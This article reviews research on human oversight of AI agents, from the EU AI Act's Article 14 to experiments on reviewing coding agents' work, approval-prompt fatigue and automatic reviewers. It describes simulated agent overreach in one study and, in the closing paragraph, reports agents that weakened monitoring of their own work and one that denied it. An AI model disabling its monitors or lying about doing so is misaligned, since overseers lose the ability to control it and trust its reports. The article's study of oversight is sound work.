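*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) found that designers in power, robotics, computing and communications still make limited use of runtime monitoring together with formal proof, and that human oversight is inadequate in all four fields. It proposes graded certification like aviation's, where the evidence an engineer must supply depends on how dangerous a failure would be.

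### What European law asks of the supervisor

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and detect anomalies
- interpret its output correctly
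- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely, with a stop button or a similar procedure.

They must also remain aware of what the Act calls automation bias, a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Another article requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

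These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed high-risk uses, including safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water, but amendments adopted in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028. A learned controller that protects a power grid would probably count as high-risk, while one that only saves energy in a cooling system might not. The Act exempts military systems such as the X-62A, and Article 14 does not apply directly to cars and civil aircraft, which have their own safety laws.

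Detecting anomalies will be the hardest duty to meet. A provider can fit a stop button and show that it works. Showing that a person can understand the limits of an opaque policy and notice when it goes wrong would require a kind of experiment that researchers have not yet run.

Article 14 also describes automation bias only as relying on an output. It omits failing to act when the system gives no output, which is the error that training did not reduce in Skitka's experiments.

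## Software agents whose work a person must check

A software agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions on a computer. Its user can usually stop it with one key and discard its work, and so already has much of the power that Article 14 asks for. Knowing when to stop the agent or reject its work is harder. Most of the evidence comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents in large numbers. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of how people use its Claude models, found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of agent actions.

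### The loop and three ways to supervise it

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a shop's website sometimes charges customers twice. The agent's model chooses an action, such as opening the file that handles payments. A surrounding program carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next action. The agent may search twenty files, change ten lines, run the tests, and change two more lines when a test fails. It finishes with a short report on what it did. This is a feedback loop like the thermostat's, except that the goal is given as a sentence and a very large learned network chooses each action.

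The developer can supervise this loop in three ways:

- *Approving each action.* The agent pauses before it edits a file or runs a command, and the developer allows or refuses it. The developer can also set rules in advance, so that some actions always go ahead and others never do.
- *Watching and interrupting.* The agent works without pausing, and the developer follows its progress and breaks in if it goes wrong.
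- *Reviewing the result.* The developer lets the agent finish, then reads and tests the new code and decides whether to keep it.

On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, approving each action is level five, watching the agent work is level six and reviewing the result is level seven. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, surveyed another 115 and found that people move between these approaches depending on the risk of the task, their trust in the agent and how much time they have.

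### How code differs from a tank or an aircraft

A plant operator can read a tank's level from a gauge at any moment, but no gauge shows whether code is correct. A program with a serious fault may look just like a correct one until someone runs it with an input that exposes the fault, so the supervisor has to devise tests as well as interpret their results.

In other ways the supervisor of an agent has an easier job. Code does not change while the developer is away, whereas a stalled aircraft keeps falling. Programmers also keep earlier versions of their files, so they can undo most changes. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A long task is more likely to include such an action. If these actions were spread randomly, a run of 100 actions would have a 55 per cent chance of including at least one. They probably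 cluster in certain kinds of work, which would leave most runs with none.

A coding agent also writes a fluent account of what it changed and why the change works, which gives the reviewer an argument for accepting it. A governor's balls, by contrast, show only the engine's speed. The same model writes both the account and the code, so one mistaken assumption can appear in both. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, experienced developers tend to assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

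### An experiment with silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people review an agent's finished work. Thirty-six people, most of whom rated their Python skills as intermediate, each did six short programming tasks. In each task they had a coding agent write one function, and they could read, edit and test the code before handing it over. The code also had to pass automatic checks, and the experimenters told participants that these covered only basic functionality.

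Each participant completed six tasks in two rounds of three. The code they received was correct in two tasks, had a defect that the automatic checks did not catch in two, and failed the checks in two, where a comment explained the problem. Participants saw how their first three solutions had done before they started the second round.

One task was to calculate what a club member owed. The silent defect was that the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but a test with a $50 charge and a $50 refund would, because the code would give $50 instead of $0.

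Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the experimenters had results. They fixed 10 of 36 in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each person's checking got:

| How the task ended | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, for example by asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
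| Looked for a plausible fault, but not the one that was there | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did more than the experimenters required. They kept looking, unlike people with the constant monitor in the 1993 complacency experiment. Most of those who missed a defect had run tests that could not have revealed it.

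People were almost as confident, on average, when they missed a defect as when they fixed it. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent differed more, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although finding and fixing a defect itself takes time. Self-rated advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the defects and beginners 17 per cent, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

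The improvement in the second round is encouraging, but participants had by then practised and seen their earlier results, and either could have contributed. One participant said that failing a task they had felt sure of suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Participants did not check more often in the second round, but more of their checks addressed a relevant risk. Developers at work seldom get such prompt feedback, because a silent defect may not surface for months.

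Professional developers might do better or worse. Two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, which gave participants more reason for suspicion than a good agent gives its users. The functions were also short. But nothing depended on the code, and one participant admitted to making less effort for that reason. The experiment had no group that wrote the code themselves or reviewed a colleague's, so it cannot show how many of these defects people would have missed without an agent.

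### Whether a visible failure makes people more careful

Several participants said that a visible failure had made them suspicious of what came next, but overall, seeing one first made no difference to how often people fixed silent defects. They fixed 14 of 36 when the silent defect came before the visible failure in a round, and 14 of 35 when it came after.

Dissanayake and colleagues then divided the later cases by whether a task with correct code came between the visible failure and the silent defect. People fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases without such a task and in 1 of 11 cases with one. This would fit the simple explanation that a failure puts people on guard and one success puts them at ease again.

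The evidence for that explanation is weak. Only six people produced the 11 results. The share of silent defects that people fixed also ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another, so a few hard tasks in the smaller group could account for much of the gap. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for each task's average difficulty, but only two tasks appeared in both groups.

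The result is also fragile. If every task were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time. One more success among the 11 would raise that to about 14 per cent. The published group figures may omit one, because they add up to 13 successes while the overall rate implies 14. The paper calls the finding suggestive.

### How often users approve and interrupt

Developers of agents can see what their users do outside the laboratory. Anthropic measured how supervision of its coding agent, Claude Code, varied with experience:

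| Measure | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user let every action go ahead automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% | About 9% |

A turn is the work an agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

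Anthropic interprets these figures as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions does not prove that they watch more closely, because users who approve every action can refuse a bad one and have less need to interrupt. People who stay for hundreds of sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. Users interrupted most often to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, which accounted for 32 per cent of interruptions. Another 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

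Users who do get prompts nearly always approve them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93 per cent, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 per cent. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented for approval. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

To measure how carefully people check an agent's work, someone has to know which actions are bad. A 97 per cent approval rate does not show that people are careless, because a perfect supervisor would approve 99 per cent of actions if only one in 100 deserved a refusal. The high rejection rate for plans does not show that people study plans more closely, since a plan gives them more to disagree with.

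### Experiments on repeated approval

Anthropic paid for such a test, in which a research vendor had 1,053 professional testers work with the agent in a test environment and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

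That decline looks like fatigue or habit, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Testers who approved without reading may have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was replacing most of its prompts with automatic review.

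People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

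| | Approved every action | A model approved some actions and passed on the rest | Set their own rules beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 11 |
| Time spent on decisions, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The model passed all seven unrequested actions on to the user, so a person approved every one that went ahead in that group. People who could set rules mostly avoided deciding, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions, compared with 40 per cent among people who reviewed every action case by case. Yan cannot explain this difference, and the comparison is not fully random because later recruits all went into the group that set rules.

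Several differences probably explain why people blocked 60 per cent of bad actions in one study and 14 per cent in the other. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of which were worth refusing, and each prompt described the action in plain language. A programmer may see hundreds of prompts, nearly all harmless, that show only a technical command. The actions also differed. Some of Yan's were a matter of taste, and most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Approving each step therefore seems to work best when prompts are few and clear.

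*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user complaints involving agents and files, and found that weaknesses in users' review of agents' actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the action had gone ahead under automatic approval, which some users had switched on to avoid answering hundreds of approval prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Such complaints cannot show how often a prompt prevented harm.

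### What happens to programmers' skills

A person who reviews code must be able to read it and find its faults. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 52 developers who were new to a particular Python library. All of them had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with the library, and half had an AI assistant. They then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for the others, and was not significantly faster. The largest gap was on debugging questions, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant, and Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns. In three, people stayed mentally involved, for example by asking for explanations, and their average scores were 65 per cent or higher. In the other three, the averages were below 40 per cent.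 The developers chose their own pattern, so those who asked for explanations may have been better learners anyway.

This experiment measured how well people learned a new skill, not whether experienced programmers lose old ones. It also used a chat assistant, which leaves the user more to do than an agent does. If handing work over reduces learning, an agent might reduce it further, but this trial did not test that.

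The evidence that developers lose skills when they use AI is mostly opinion. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64 per cent of practitioners named skill degradation as a problem, and the same share reported significant learning benefits from AI. Respondents in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that with AI they consulted documentation and stepped through code with a debugger less often, and lost track of what their code was supposed to do more often, but they reported practically no change in finding and fixing bugs.

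Finished work is a poor guide to a programmer's skill. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) studied the records of 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces. Yao points out that two people can produce the same AI-assisted output even if one used AI to learn and the other used it to avoid practising. A manager who looked only at their code could not tell which would make a competent reviewer.

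### The claim that agents wear down their own supervisors

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi accept Bainbridge's point that automation deprives people of the practice they need to take over, and argue that the design of agents makes this worse. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and then asks for approval. Users tire and start to approve by habit. As they do less of the work themselves, they also become less able to judge it.

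Their most original argument is that careless approvals can make later agents harder to supervise. Developers may treat an approval as a sign that the agent did well, and use it to evaluate or train the next version. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, even if no developer intends this. Users will then find it even harder to notice mistakes, and their approvals will become even less reliable. A controller on a chemical plant has no comparable effect, because its operator's inattention does not change how the next controller behaves.

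Each step in this argument is plausible, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred AI models that flattered them. But they give no example of careless approvals making a coding agent harder to supervise, and they did not test the remedies in their position paper.

One remedy is to plant known errors in an agent's output and check whether the reviewer catches them. If the reviewer misses one, the employer can schedule a break, a change of task or more training. Planted errors also work well as a measurement. The dangerous commands and silent defects planted in the two coding experiments exposed problems that approval rates and people's own confidence had not.

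There is less evidence that planted errors make people more careful. The 36 programmers improved after seeing their results, but there was no comparison group without that feedback. Planted errors are also a slow way to measure how well someone reviews. Suppose a developer reviews 100 changes a week and one contains a planted error. After ten weeks, a manager who sets the pass mark at seven catches out of ten would wrongly fail about one in eight reviewers who catch 80 per cent of errors, and wrongly pass about one in six who catch only half. Planting more errors would give a faster answer but take up more of the reviewers' time, and someone has to make sure that every planted error is removed.

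A second remedy is regular practice without AI. Shen and Tamkin's trial supports this indirectly, because developers who solved the problems themselves understood the library better. The trial did not test practice at intervals over months, so it does not show how much practice an experienced developer needs.

The third is to rotate people between tasks, or between working with AI and without it. In Mackworth's clock test, a half-hour break restored detection completely, and the testers' falling refusal rate suggests that breaks might also help during long sessions with an agent. But reviewing code takes much more thought than watching a pointer, and a reviewer who has just moved to an unfamiliar project may miss faults that its regular reviewer would catch.

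Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how long reviewers take. The 36 programmers took longer over the defects they caught, which gives the idea some support. But reviewers who know their employer is timing them can leave the window open without reading more carefully. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and the risk that employers will use the data for surveillance.

They accept that better displays would help, but not that displays would solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) supports this view. It tested a new display showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

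### Reviewing results and automatic review

Many developers think people should not be asked to approve each action an agent takes. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, makes a similar case for the programming tool Cursor, because people stop reading prompts carefully after seeing many of them. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users of coding agents preferred to check in at key milestones. One such check could replace dozens of prompts and give the developer something substantial to judge.

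People who review an agent's results can miss subtle bugs, a worry that 13 of the same 21 users named. The experiment with silent defects tested this kind of supervision, and people missed 43 of the 71 defects. Most developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) also found supervising agents demanding, even when their workload had decreased. The paper recommends letting developers undo an agent's actions so that they don't have to catch every problem beforehand.

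Undoing an agent's work helps only if someone notices the problem and going back removes it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by groups of AI agents. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72 per cent of runs, evidence of the error appeared before the failure, but the agents rarely acted on it. Restoring the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In most of the others, the agents would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. An AI model classified the runs, and the sample contains only failures, so these figures do not show how often undoing works in everyday use.

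The case for automatic review is stronger, at least for single dangerous commands. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a separate AI model, blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands in its study, or 89 per cent. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding a person would have raised the share blocked to 89.6 per cent. In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic review the default for its individual and team plans.

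Automatic review is being compared with people who mostly did not read the prompts. An earlier version of the reviewer missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic says that automatic review should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high. It also found serious unintended harm in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with automatic review, but users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

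Automatic review also covers less than a person who checks the result. It can stop an agent from deleting a database, but it isn't designed to detect that a billing program ignores refunds. A sensible division would leave individual commands to the automatic reviewer and have the developer focus on the plan and on tests of the finished code. Nobody has yet compared that arrangement with the alternatives in a controlled trial.

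An automatic reviewer can also fail in the same way as the agent if both rest on similar models, much as the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot compared two positions that came from the same instruments. It also gives no protection if the agent can interfere with it. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring of their own work and that one had then denied it, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. A jammed steam governor could not disconnect the stop mechanism that guarded against its failure. Engineers therefore have to put automatic review where the agent cannot change it, and someone has to check, without relying on what the agent reports, that the review is still running.
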